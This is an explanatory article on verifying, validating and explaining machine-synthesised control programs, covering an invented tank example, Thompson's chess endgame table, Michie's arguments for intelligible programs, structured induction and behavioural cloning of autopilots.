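# Checking machine-synthesised control programs in safety-critical systems

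## What a synthesised control program is and what checking it means

A control program repeatedly reads sensors and sets actuators to steer a physical process. Examples include autopilots, reactor shutdown systems and the logic behind a conveyor belt. For most of their history, engineers wrote these programs line by line. A synthesised control program is one that a machine produced by inducing rules from recorded examples, by trial and error, or by generating code from a description in ordinary language. People still have to approve the program before it runs and supervise it afterwards, but they didn't write it. They can read it, test it, prove that it has certain properties, and ask whether those are the properties that matter. A program can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

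### The control loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts of a control loop as sensors that take measurements, a controller that turns the measurements into commands, and actuators, such as valves, switches and motors, that carry out the commands. Engineers call the physical process the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor or an aircraft. The program and the plant form a closed loop because the commands change the plant, which changes the next sensor readings, and the program responds to those readings.

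The rest of this section uses a small invented example. A tank holds 100 units of liquid. Up to 6 units flow in each second, and the program cannot control this inflow. The drain removes 10 units per second when open. A sensor reports the level once a second. At each reading, the program commands the drain to be open or closed, and the drain responds one second after the reading. The program must prevent the tank from overflowing.

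Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a simulated environment for trying out factory control programs, write the loop as three updates that repeat at every step. The program computes outputs from its inputs and its memory, the plant moves to a new state under those outputs and under outside conditions, and the new state determines the next inputs. The tank needs only two lines. Let $L_t$ be the level at second $t$ and $q_t$ the inflow over the following second, somewhere between 0 and 6. Let $d_t$ be 1 if the drain is open during that second and 0 if it is closed. Then, as long as the tank is not empty,

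$L_{t+1} = L_t + q_t - 10\,d_t$

$d_{t+1} = 1$ if the program commands "open" on the reading $L_t$, and $0$ otherwise.

The step from $t$ to $t+1$ in the second line is the delay. It is easy to miss, and it causes most of the problems described below.

Whether such a loop is safety-critical depends on what happens when it fails. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, applies the term to any system whose failure could have unacceptable consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or harm to the environment. Knight also counts emergency telephone services and even the structural-analysis software engineers use to design buildings. A tank of rainwater in a field is not safety-critical, but it would be if it held acid and stood above a walkway, even with the same program running it. According to *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE,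 developers of such systems must produce evidence of reliability before anyone deploys them.

### Three routes to a synthesised program

Rule induction starts from recorded cases. The algorithm splits the cases on the attribute that best separates them by outcome, then repeats the process within each part until a few logical conditions describe what is left. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) reviews several industrial uses. At Westinghouse, a researcher collected the manufacturing settings for good and bad batches of nuclear fuel pellets and induced rules that predicted pellet quality from those settings. Plant technicians used the rules to run the process, which brought the company more than ten million dollars of extra business a year.

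Suppose an experienced worker ran the tank's drain by hand for a month in which the inflow stayed near 4. In the log, the drain is open at readings of 90 and above and closed below 90. An induction algorithm given this log will return the rule "open the drain when the reading is 90 or more", which fits every record. The log has no records with an inflow of 6, so nothing in the data could have led to a lower threshold.

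A reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, usually in the form of a deep neural network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). For the tank, the reward might be one point for each second without an overflow and a large penalty for an overflow. Training on the real tank would spill liquid, so developers prefer simulators. But according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), chemical engineers can rarely collect enough experimental data for training, and their detailed models are often too slow to generate it in bulk. A policy trained on a simplified simulator inherits the simulator's errors.

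In code generation, a language model writes the program text. Kim and colleagues study models that turn a written task description into code for PLCs (programmable logic controllers), the industrial computers that run most factory equipment. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) puts the language model inside a search. The plant is a simulated steel mill that thins a hot slab over a series of passes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed three strategies in words, picked one, wrote it as a Python function, received detailed results from eight simulated scenarios, and tried again. The language model supplied the candidates and trial and error selected among them, so the routes can be combined.

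*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the term formal synthesis for the deductive route, in which a tool derives the program from a precise statement of requirements and the derivation guarantees that the program meets them. Induced, learned and generated programs come without that guarantee, so people who want it have to establish it afterwards.

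### Trees, tables and networks

The tank rule can take several forms that behave identically. As a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no tests ending in an action, it has a single test, which checks whether the reading is at least 90. As a look-up table, which pairs every situation with an action, it has 101 rows for whole-number readings from 0 to 100, with "closed" in the first 90 and "open" in the last 11. A table doesn't include reasons for its actions, though the pattern is easy to see here. With three more sensors that have 100 possible values each, the table would grow to about a hundred million rows.

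A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function replaces a negative sum with zero, so the unit computes $\max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the inputs, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. One such unit is enough to control the tank. It computes $\max(0,\ \text{reading} - 80)$, and the drain opens when the result is 10 or more. This gives the same behaviour as the rule with the threshold at 90, although the number 90 does not appear in it.

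A reader can work out the threshold by mental arithmetic when the network has one unit, but not when it has hundreds. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its sum along, so a network of $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, and it computes a different linear formula in each. Marzari and colleagues note that checking such networks exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on the worst cases.

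Langley and Simon hold that experts do not necessarily find logical rules easier to understand than other representations, though in some fields they do. Part of the reason is the size of the rule sets. They describe a British Petroleum system for configuring the vessels that separate gas from oil. Induction from 1,600 examples produced some 2,500 rules, which the company translated into 14,000 lines of Fortran.

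### Reading and testing the tank rule

Anyone can follow the learned tank rule from input to action, but reading it does not reveal that it is unsafe, because that depends on the plant's inflow limit, drain rate and delay, which the rule does not state. Readable code can also mislead. The best steel-rolling program that Siboni and colleagues obtained contains a branch labelled "conservative" that splits the remaining work into two passes. The branch looks like a sensible precaution, but it never runs because an earlier line handles every case that would reach it.

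Testing means running the program in chosen situations and looking at the outcome. At an inflow of 4, the worst case is a reading just under 90. The drain stays closed, the next reading is just under 94, the program commands "open", and the level reaches just under 98 before the drain responds. Every trial at that inflow therefore passes.

Testing at the maximum inflow, the obvious remedy, helps less than it appears to. All the trials below use the learned threshold of 90 and start with the drain closed.

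| Steady inflow | Starting level | Level near the top, second by second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89, 93, 97, 91 | no overflow |
| 6 | 0 | 84, 90, 96, 92, 88, 84, then the same again | no overflow, however long the trial |
| 6 | 3 | 87, 93, 99, 95, 91, 87, 83, 89, 95, 101 | overflow on the second filling |
| 6 | 5 | 89, 95, 101 | overflow on the first filling |

An engineer who starts with an empty tank, opens the inlet fully and watches for a week will see nothing wrong. The problem occurs only when a reading is at least 88 but less than 90 while the drain is closed. The level then rises another 12 units over the next two seconds, so from just under 90 it can approach 102. If the tank starts with 3 units, the first filling stops at 99, and a tester might well be satisfied with the program.

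Real systems face far more situations than this tank. Knight considers verification by testing impossible for systems that must be extremely dependable. Even a moderate target requires many tests. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, for example, had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. By ordinary statistics, an engineer needs about 30,000 consecutive passes on randomly drawn demands to be 95% confident of that. Knight reports that the system passed 48% of the actual tests, and that for many of the others the testers could not determine whether it had passed. Testing therefore also requires a way to know the correct outcome.

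### Verification

A specification is a precise statement of what the program, or the closed loop, must always or never do. For the tank, the specification is that the level never reaches 100. Verification means showing that the program meets its specification in every case the model covers.

Suppose the program opens the drain at readings of $T$ or more, and the tank starts below $T$ with the drain closed. The level can rise only while the drain is closed. After the first second, a closed drain means that the reading one second earlier was below $T$. Between that reading and the end of the current second, the level rises by at most two seconds' inflow, or 12 units, so it always stays below $T + 12$. With a threshold of 88 or less, it never reaches 100. Unlike any set of trials, this argument covers both steady and erratic inflows, however many times the tank fills.

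For a threshold of 90, the same argument gives a bound of 102. A bound above 100 does not by itself prove that the program fails, but the trial starting from 5 does. A concrete case like this, in which the program breaks its specification, is called a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking, a family of methods that explore every possible run of a model and either confirm that it meets the specification or return a counterexample. They contrast it with falsification, which only searches for counterexamples and guarantees nothing if it finds none.

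In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) checked a similar tank, whose level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 with it off. Their hand-written monitor signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5, and the pump reacts two seconds after each signal. The checking algorithm starts from the possible initial states, adds every state that can follow, and repeats until it finds no new ones. With it, they showed in 0.4 seconds that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches. The design has no slack, because the two-second delay takes the level from 10 up to 12 and from 5 down to 1. The procedure does not always finish, and Alur and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system of this general kind.

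Proving that each decision meets a requirement does not prove that the whole run is safe. The learned rule provably satisfies the claim "at every reading from 90 to 100, the program commands the drain to open", yet the tank still overflows. Marzari and colleagues call checks of single decisions step-wise and checks of whole runs multi-step. Step-wise tools are the most mature and need no model of the plant. Multi-step checks need a model and much more computation, but only they can determine whether the tank overflows.

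A proof about the closed loop is only as reliable as the model it uses. If the drain valve ages and takes two seconds to respond, the level has three seconds to rise, and with a threshold of 88 it can reach up to 106. The proving software can also be wrong. Siboni and colleagues found that their tool had wrongly "proved" one property for 63 programs because it kept outdated values for code it could not translate.

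### Validation, "always" and "eventually"

A program that holds the drain open at all times keeps the level below 100 for any allowed inflow. It is easy to read, passes every overflow test, and has a one-line proof. It is also useless, because the tank never fills. The fault is in the specification, which doesn't require the tank to fill, so verifying the program against "never reach 100" cannot expose it.

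Validation means judging whether the specification and the model capture what people need. In NASA's engineering guidance, verification proves that "the product was done right", and validation that "the right product was done".

The tank's specification lacks a requirement that something should happen. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris and colleagues define the two time words that matter most here. "Always" requires a condition to hold now and at every later moment. "Eventually" requires it to hold now or at some later moment. The original specification is "always (level below 100)". A better one adds "always eventually (level at least 50)", which means that at every moment, the tank must be at least half full then or later. The permanently open drain fails this requirement. A threshold of 88 satisfies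 it, provided the inflow never drops below, say, 1 unit per second. This condition is needed because no program can fill the tank without inflow.

A run that breaks an "always" requirement does so at an identifiable moment, but a run that has not yet met an "eventually" requirement might still meet it later. Requirements therefore use deadlines, such as "eventually, within 60 seconds", which a variant called signal temporal logic provides. Kim and colleagues similarly score programs separately on whether the plant reaches its goal in time and whether it ever breaks a safety constraint.

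The open drain is an exaggerated example, but Siboni and colleagues found the same kind of problem in practice. They had proved that none of their 174 steel-rolling programs would request a reduction that overshot the target thickness, exceeded the permitted limit or was negative. The highest-scoring program still got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar scenarios. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The largest reduction allowed was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish in one pass, so the program skipped the finishing step. It requested a 0.5 mm pass instead, but the simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated the request until the run ended. All three safety properties held throughout. One extra line of specification, requiring a real reduction whenever one is possible and needed, would have caught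 the fault.

Validation can also lapse when conditions change. Langley and Simon describe a Slovenian steelworks that induced a decision tree from an expert chemist's judgements about the emulsion that cools and lubricates its rolling mill. When the works later changed the emulsion and its supplier, the tree stopped giving satisfactory answers. Adjusting it by hand did not help, so the developers had to collect new examples and work out new attributes with the chemist. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies that apply mathematical proof and related methods to learned systems, and lists limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps.

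### The assessor and the operator

Both assessors and operators rely on these checks. The assessor is the engineer or regulator who decides before use whether the system may run. The operator supervises the system while it runs and must decide whether to step in. At Westinghouse, technicians worked with the induced rules only after experienced process engineers had examined them and found them acceptable.

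An assessor has time and can ask for more evidence. For the tank, a good file would contain the proof for a threshold of 88, measurements showing that the inflow stays at or below 6 and that the drain responds within a second, and an explanation of why "never reach 100" and "always eventually half full" are the right requirements. The assessor does not strictly need to know why the program picks a particular action at a particular reading if the proof covers every reading.

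The operator has to deal with one situation in a few seconds. Suppose the level is at 97 and still rising after the drain should have opened. Either the valve is stuck or more than 10 units a second are coming in. The operator might be able to free a stuck valve with the hand wheel, but a flood calls for closing the inlet. The proof doesn't help, because it applies only when neither happens. The operator needs to see which reading triggered the last command, whether the drain responded, and what the program will do next. The one-line rule shows most of this at a glance. A look-up table with a hundred million rows would give the current command but no reason for it, even if somebody had proved every row safe.

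## The chess table that masters could not read, and Michie's warning about control rooms

By 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had computed a look-up table for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The table is a complete policy for this ending, with a correct move for every position, but it contains no reasons for the moves. Although chess is not an industrial process, the British artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie saw a warning about control rooms in what happened when strong players played against the table.

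### Computing an ending backwards

With best play, the side with the queen wins this ending from all but a few starting positions. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing it, so he had the computer work out every position backwards from the end of the game. The computer starts with finished positions, in which the queen's side has captured the rook or given checkmate, and looks for positions one move earlier. When the queen's side is to move, it wins if at least one move leads to a finished position. When the rook's side is to move, it loses only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as lost. The computer repeats both steps, going further back each time, until it finds no new won or lost positions.

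Let $D(p)$ be the number of moves the queen's side still needs from position $p$. Finished positions have $D = 0$. For the others, with $p'$ running over all positions one legal move away,

$D(p) = 1 + \min D(p')$ if the queen's side is to move,

$D(p) = \max D(p')$ if the rook's side is to move and every $p'$ has a value.

If a position never gets a value, the rook's side can escape. When the program played the rook's side, it chose the move with the largest $D$ to delay defeat as long as possible. The largest value in the ending is 31. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, give the table's size as four million positions. The chess software company ChessBase gives 1.9 million legal positions. The two figures roughly agree if the larger one counts each arrangement twice, once with each player to move.

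The calculation also proves the table correct. The specification is to hold out as long as possible, and the table meets it at every position because the formula compares all the legal moves there. Few control programs are verified this completely.

### Toronto, and Browne's rematch

Thompson presented the program in Toronto at the 1977 meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing. He invited two International Masters to take the queen's side: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Every position they faced was winning, but they never won in many attempts.

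The program's handling of the rook confused the masters most. Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, because a queen can check the king and attack a lone rook at the same time. The king has to deal with the check, and the rook is lost. Thompson's program repeatedly separated the two, which looks to a master like a beginner's mistake or a bug. The masters' rule is right in most positions but wrong in some, and the computer had found the exceptions by checking every position. When Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind a move, the only explanation available was that the move was in the table.

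Part of the reason could be put into words after all. Endgame manuals now teach a defence in which the rook goes to a distant square on the same diagonal as the enemy king, preferably at least three squares from it, where the queen has trouble setting up a fork. A person can remember this rule, but the table doesn't state it, so somebody had to find it by studying the play.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster (the rank above International Master), played against the table in 1978. Bell Laboratories' chess program Belle used it to play the rook's side from a position that Browne could have won in 31 moves with perfect play. Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and after 45 Browne saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw. He studied the ending, played again later that month and won the rook on move 50, which the newspaper column *Mark Rubery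 Chess* also records. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on the games, highlights the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly put the program in zugzwang, a position where having to move is a disadvantage.

The rematch counts against any claim that the table's play was beyond human understanding, but it is weak evidence that Browne understood the table. He learned how to win, which does not require predicting or explaining the table's replies. He also used all 50 moves the rules allowed, though no position in this ending needs more than 31. And he had time to study between games, whereas a supervisor who sees a control program do something strange has to decide what to do while it is happening.

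### Surprise or malfunction?

Michie and Johnston argue that people who supervise a machine must be able to tell a surprising action from a malfunction. A look-up table gives them no reasons to judge by, and a program that decides by exhaustive search gives them far too many to take in. Adding an explanatory display at the end cannot repair either program, so they conclude that designers must build programs whose reasoning people can follow from the start.

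They imagine two supervisors of an automated factory, a transport network or a defence system. The program does the industrial or military equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors ask each other whether it has broken down, but each time they query it, they get the same answer. In air traffic control, a giant scheduling program might send East Coast flights to Dallas or ground harmless aircraft for no apparent reason. If a missile-warning system reports twenty Russian missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask how it reached that conclusion. They put nuclear power in the same class.

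Supervisors need to know whether a system is malfunctioning, but they don't always need an explanation to find out. An engineer who suspects that a row of Thompson's table has become corrupted can look up the positions one move away and check whether the formula for $D$ still holds, without knowing the reason for the move. The rules of chess don't change, but equipment in a plant wears out, as with the tank's ageing drain valve, so an intact control table can still give the wrong command. A reason such as "the inlet is closed" gives the supervisor something to check. Supervisors therefore need explanations when a plant can drift away from its model and somebody has the time and authority to step in. In a loop that goes wrong faster than a person can react, explanations help the assessor beforehand and the investigator afterwards.

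### The human window

Michie and Johnston place programs on a scale from those that store a great deal and calculate little, such as Thompson's, to those that store little and calculate a great deal, such as a chess program that looks ahead through millions of continuations. The human window is the narrow band in between where a person can manage both the storage and the calculation. A program's position on the scale does not determine its strength, so a program inside the window can be strong or weak.

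In *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, Michie (1986) roughly estimated how much information people can process and store. People take in about 30 bits a second, make about 18 mental discriminations a second, hold about seven items in short-term memory, and can store some 10 billion bits by the age of 50. Each figure could be off by about 30 per cent. Muggleton and Michie reprinted the estimates ten years later in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*.

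By these figures, a person could read one row of the table a second, since a row needs roughly 30 bits, 24 of them for the squares of the four pieces. Reading all four million rows would take 46 days without sleep, and they would fill about one per cent of a lifetime's memory. A person could therefore store the table but would struggle to understand it, because the rows come with nothing to connect them, and a reader who can hold seven items in mind at once has little chance of seeing a pattern across four million.

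At the other end of the scale, Michie and Johnston imagine a search program that prints its entire analysis, perhaps a hundred million positions, when asked "why?" At 18 discriminations a second, that is 64 days of work. This step is their least convincing, because a search program doesn't have to print everything. Chess programs commonly display the expected line of play, and a user who prefers another move can enter it and see the reply that defeats it. A dozen moves fit easily in the window. They leave out the general plan a human teacher would give, but they are much more than Thompson could offer Berliner and Day.

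### Three Mile Island and the steel mill

The main real-world example in *The Creative Computer* is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a stuck valve cut off the secondary cooling water, and the reactor core began to overheat. A relief valve then stuck open and released radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A reactor inspector later told Congress that he had been unable to follow events and had missed an indication that some hydrogen had exploded. President Carter's commission found that confusion had led the operators to act inappropriately, which turned an incident into a serious accident.

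No synthesised program was involved in the Three Mile Island accident. People had designed the instruments and alarms, and the operators were struggling to understand the state of the plant, not a program's strategy. The accident is good evidence that more information can make supervisors worse at their job, but it tells us nothing about look-up tables. It also does not fit well with the claim that better displays are not enough, since the display was much of what went wrong.

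A less famous case in the same chapter fits the argument better. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated steel-rolling mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs. They stood back, sometimes left the control pulpits empty, and intervened late. The designers had also enclosed the steel strip, so the operators couldn't see it. The consultants wanted displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the process. People had written these programs too, but here the operators did have trouble understanding what the program was doing.

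Michie and Johnston also cite three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack in 1979 and 1980. The first happened because an operator loaded an exercise tape by mistake, the second because a single chip failed, and the third because engineers reproduced the chip fault as a test. Staff cancelled all three within minutes. In the two accidental cases, even a perfectly readable decision rule would have raised the same alarm, so an operator asking "what makes you think that?" would have needed to know where the data had come from.

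### What transparency costs

Michie and Johnston have an imagined "technomorph" argue the opposing view. The technomorph says that machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for each will differ. If Anatoly Karpov, then among the world's strongest players, cannot search a million positions in his head, that is no reason to make a computer copy his limits. Michie and Johnston agree that the technomorph is right about getting the most from the machine, but they answer that machines keep getting cheaper and people do not, so society can accept some loss of performance in exchange for transparency.

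That answer works when it only makes the program slower or requires a bigger computer, but not when it leads to worse decisions, because cheaper hardware can't compensate for an accident. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems later accepted enormous computed tables to improve performance.

How much accuracy is lost by requiring readable rules depends on the task. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes experiments on recognising illegal positions with a king and rook against a king. Decision trees induced from the bare coordinates of the pieces did no better than always guessing "legal", which is right 67% of the time. When researchers added the differences between coordinates, the trees reached about 98%, but each was opaque, with 40 to 50 nodes. A program using inductive logic programming, which writes what it learns as logical rules, produced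 short, clear rules from 100 examples, and its best set scored 91%.

The seven-point loss came from the learning program and was not needed for clarity. A professional data analyst working from the raw examples took two days to find a short and completely correct rule: a position is illegal if the rook attacks the black king, the kings stand next to each other, or two pieces share a square. In the queen-and-rook ending, however, the methods that chess manuals teach sometimes take longer than the table's shortest win, because a systematic plan is easier to remember. A few extra moves don't matter as long as the total stays within 50, but extra steps might do serious harm in a plant with a tight safety margin.

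Michie and Johnston accept black boxes for tasks of low to middling complexity, such as a program that schedules jobs better than a project director does. They insist on a transparent program when a problem is so hard that people and machines must solve it together, or when lives or the economy depend on it. A task can meet the second condition without the first. Controlling a drain valve on an acid tank is simple, but lives depend on it, and a proof may be more useful there than an explanation.

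*The Creative Computer* ends its argument by suggesting that authorities may one day refuse to certify a system on which many people depend if nobody can understand its strategies. Michie and Johnston compare this to vehicle inspectors, who once checked only that a car was roadworthy and later began to check noise and fumes. They propose no test of whether a system can be understood. Used alone, the criterion would require an assessor to reject Thompson's table, which provably plays as well as possible, and could let the assessor pass the readable but unsafe tank rule with its threshold of 90.

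### Shapiro's layered rules

One possible remedy was to compress a table into rules by induction. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, tells how Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, tried this on the ending of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to recognise positions in which the knight's side would soon lose the knight or be checkmated. Quinlan's algorithm, ID3, built a decision tree of 177 nodes from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best search program he could write by hand. When he showed it to a chess master, the master could make no sense of any part of it, even though a person can read every test in such a tree and follow it from position to verdict.

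Alen Shapiro's answer was structured induction, which splits a problem into named parts and induces a small tree for each. He worked on the 209,718 positions with a king and pawn against a king and rook where White is to move and the pawn is one step from becoming a queen. Ordinary induction from 36 basic attributes gave a single tree of 83 nodes, which Michie calls a theory for Martians.

Shapiro then brought in a chess master. He showed the master a series of positions, asked which properties mattered for judging each one, and kept a list of them until it stabilised. The master could not say how the properties combined into a verdict, so Shapiro used the induction algorithm to work that out from examples. Some properties were themselves complicated, so he repeated the process for those one level down. The result had eight intermediate concepts, all named by the master, on four levels.

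The computer also put the rules into English. Under the top rule, White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise White wins only if none of four obstacles is present: a simple way for Black to delay the pawn, a black piece controlling the pawn's promotion square, a stalemated white king, or a delayed threat of a skewer (an attack along a line through one piece to another behind it). Readers can look up what counts as a simple delay in the tree for that concept.

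Specialists who questioned the system felt that it grasped this small domain better than they did at every level. Michie reports this impression but no test of whether they could then judge new positions more accurately. Researchers later ran experiments on this kind of question. The eight concepts also came from a person. Structured induction recovers how an expert's ideas fit together, but the expert must supply the ideas and many hours of work. Michie's own company wrote those hours into its contracts. Brian Gaines, a researcher at the University of Calgary, claimed to get a transparent solution from the same 36 attributes with a different method, organised around rules and their exceptions, though Michie considered it too early to judge.

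Industry took up structured induction more readily than universities did. At a waste-water plant in Ronneby, Sweden, engineers and a water-purification specialist built modules to reduce nitrogen, one for each step in the control sequence, with each module's output feeding the next. From 1993, the plant used them for control and for diagnosing errors. New operators also trained on them by setting up imaginary situations and trying different actions, roughly as Browne was able to do between his two games.

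### Superarticulacy and the duality principle

Michie thought the problem extended beyond induced programs. With Danny Kopec, a chess master and computer scientist, he wrote a report for the European Economic Community on mismatches between how machines represent a task and the concepts people use for it. Apparently referring to the same work, Michie said that a two-year study had found worrying opacity in hand-programmed systems, and that cheap, automatically generated code could only add to it. If the mismatch lies in the representation, a friendlier screen will not remove it, which is why Michie and Johnston demanded that designers start from human concepts.

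Michie's 1986 lecture was about a more hopeful possibility, superarticulacy, in which a machine-made set of rules expresses a skill more fully than the experts who have it can. His 1985 article describes an early example, in which researchers in Illinois induced rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases, and also wrote rules from interviews with a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen. On 376 new plants, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time and the induced rules more than 99%. He improved his own rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's as his reference material. The expert chose to work with the more accurate rules, so the technomorph's trade-off did not arise. But diagnosing a plant from a list of symptoms is much easier to put into words than a strategy that unfolds over 31 moves.

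In 1996 Muggleton and Michie proposed a compromise, the duality principle, which says that software that deals with people should have two connected layers. The lower layer does the fast, accurate computation and need not be intelligible to people. The upper layer holds statements in logic about the program's goals, intentions and specifications, which people can question while the program runs and which translate easily into ordinary language. Their example is an electronic diary. The user clicks on a few dates, and the upper layer proposes a meeting every Thursday except on public holidays and the children's birthdays. The user approves or corrects this rule, and conventional code handles the calendar arithmetic and the display.

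They also define an interaction as intelligible if the machine's descriptions of the concepts used in it remain logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts. This definition is exact but hard to apply, because Shapiro's chess master could not have written his concepts down in logic to compare with the machine's.

The duality principle would let engineers keep a fast table or network as the lower layer of a control program and add an upper layer that the operator could question. It also adds a new risk, because the upper layer's explanation could be clear and reasonable but not match what the lower layer does. Muggleton and Michie liken the upper layer to a formal specification, so somebody would still have to verify the lower layer against it.

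## Autopilots induced from pilots' flight logs

Shapiro could ask his chess master which properties of a position mattered, but a pilot lining up with a runway makes corrections too fast to think about and usually can't explain them afterwards. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls such skills sub-cognitive and describes an experiment with a simulated container crane. Six volunteers learned to operate the crane using a moving picture of it. Six others did just as well with only six changing numbers and two unnamed controls, without being told that they were operating a crane.

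In behavioural cloning, a computer records what a skilled person does and in what situation, and an induction algorithm derives rules that lead from situations to actions, so there is no need to interview the person about the skill. Michie and two colleagues first demonstrated the method in 1990 on the task of balancing a pole. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), including Michie, tried it on an aircraft in a flight simulator. They wanted rules that people could read, partly to learn what the skill consists of and partly to train pilots better.

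### From the log to an autopilot

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. The plan had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left back towards the runway, line up with it, descend, and land. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator recorded the aircraft's speed, position and angles along with the control settings. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, and the full log held about 90,000. Apart from the rudder, which nobody used, the pilots had four controls: the elevator (which tips the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust, and the flaps (which give the wings more lift).

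Pairing each action with the instrument readings at the same instant would have been misleading, because the pilot was reacting to something earlier. People take at least a second to respond to a sudden event in flight, and they often prepare a response before the event happens. The team couldn't know what had prompted each action, so they settled for logging it with the simulator's state a fixed time earlier, taken from a buffer of recent states.

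C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, induced each autopilot from a single pilot's flights, because pilots fly the same plan differently. One might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator. C4.5 built a separate decision tree for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages, so a complete autopilot had 28 trees.

Human pilots make many stray movements, and a tree that fits every record has branches that reproduce them. The team therefore pruned the trees, cutting branches near the leaves, and tried the shorter versions in the simulator. They kept pruning until the rule "broke" and could no longer control the plane, then chose the smallest tree that could still fly it. This gave the most readable version, but which branches remained depended on a single test. A branch that matters only in a gust has no effect on a calm flight, so pruning can remove it without anybody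 noticing.

Another program translated the trees into if-statements in C. The autopilot delayed each command by the same lag the team had used for the log, then averaged recent commands so that the stick moved smoothly. Hand-written code determined which stage the flight had reached and switched to the four trees for that stage. People had therefore supplied the stages, the switching, the delay and the smoothing, leaving only the rules for moving the controls to the machine.

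### Reading the induced rules

From one pilot's flights, C4.5 induced this elevator rule for take-off, rearranged here without changing its effect:

```
if elevation > 4:       level pitch
else if airspeed > 0:   pitch up 5
else:                   level pitch
```

Elevation is the angle of the nose above the horizon in degrees, and "pitch up 5" is a large pull on the stick. If the nose is already more than 4 degrees up, the autopilot keeps the stick level. Otherwise, it pulls the stick back hard as soon as the aircraft is moving.

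Under this take-off rule, the aircraft's nose usually reaches 11 degrees, close to the angle the pilot flew, because the stick stays back for a while after the nose passes 4 degrees. The tank's level overshot its threshold for the same reason. The rule is easy to follow, but it omits this delay, which a reader has to know to predict what the rule will do. Many readers would therefore conclude that the aircraft climbs with its nose at 4 degrees.

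A left turn uses two trees. The roller tree banks the aircraft until the wings tilt by 8 degrees. The elevator tree pulls the stick back when the tilt exceeds 2 degrees, and harder when it exceeds 10. Neither tree refers to the other, but they produce a coordinated turn because the tilt from the rollers triggers the elevator rule. This connection runs through the aircraft, so studying one tree alone won't reveal it. Sammut explains that the real turning rules were quite complex and that he shows heavily over-pruned versions to make them understandable.

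### Smoother than the pilot

The autopilots flew very smoothly. Michie and his colleagues had seen the same thing in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. A pilot who lets the nose drift and then jerks it back leaves records that are inconsistent with the rest of the log, and pruning appears to remove the branches that describe them. Averaging the commands probably helped too, since it would smooth any program's output.

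*Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) compares a clone with its pilot on level left turns in a simulated F-16. The clone used one tree to decide whether a control needed changing and another to decide by how much. Camacho flew 90 turns, and the clone then completed all 90. The clone held its climb rate and bank angle closer to target, with average errors of 94 feet per minute and 0.5 degrees, against 194 feet per minute and 0.7 degrees for Camacho. It was worse at holding altitude, with an average error of 34 feet against his 21.

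### Large, opaque and brittle

Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, write that the original method's rule sets were very often large and difficult to understand, and that its autopilots could fail when the starting conditions changed or something disturbed the flight. The take-off program had 221 lines of C, and the landing program had 8,542, induced from 8,428 examples. They note that C code exaggerates the size of a decision tree, but by less than a factor of two. Even at half its length, the landing program would be closer to storing the pilot's actions than to summarising them.

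The clones were brittle because the pilots' logs had few examples of getting back on course. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading can leave the controls alone. In 1994 Arentz, a student at Sammut's university, added random disturbances such as turbulence to the training simulator. The pilots then had to make corrections, and the clones that learned from them coped better with changed conditions.

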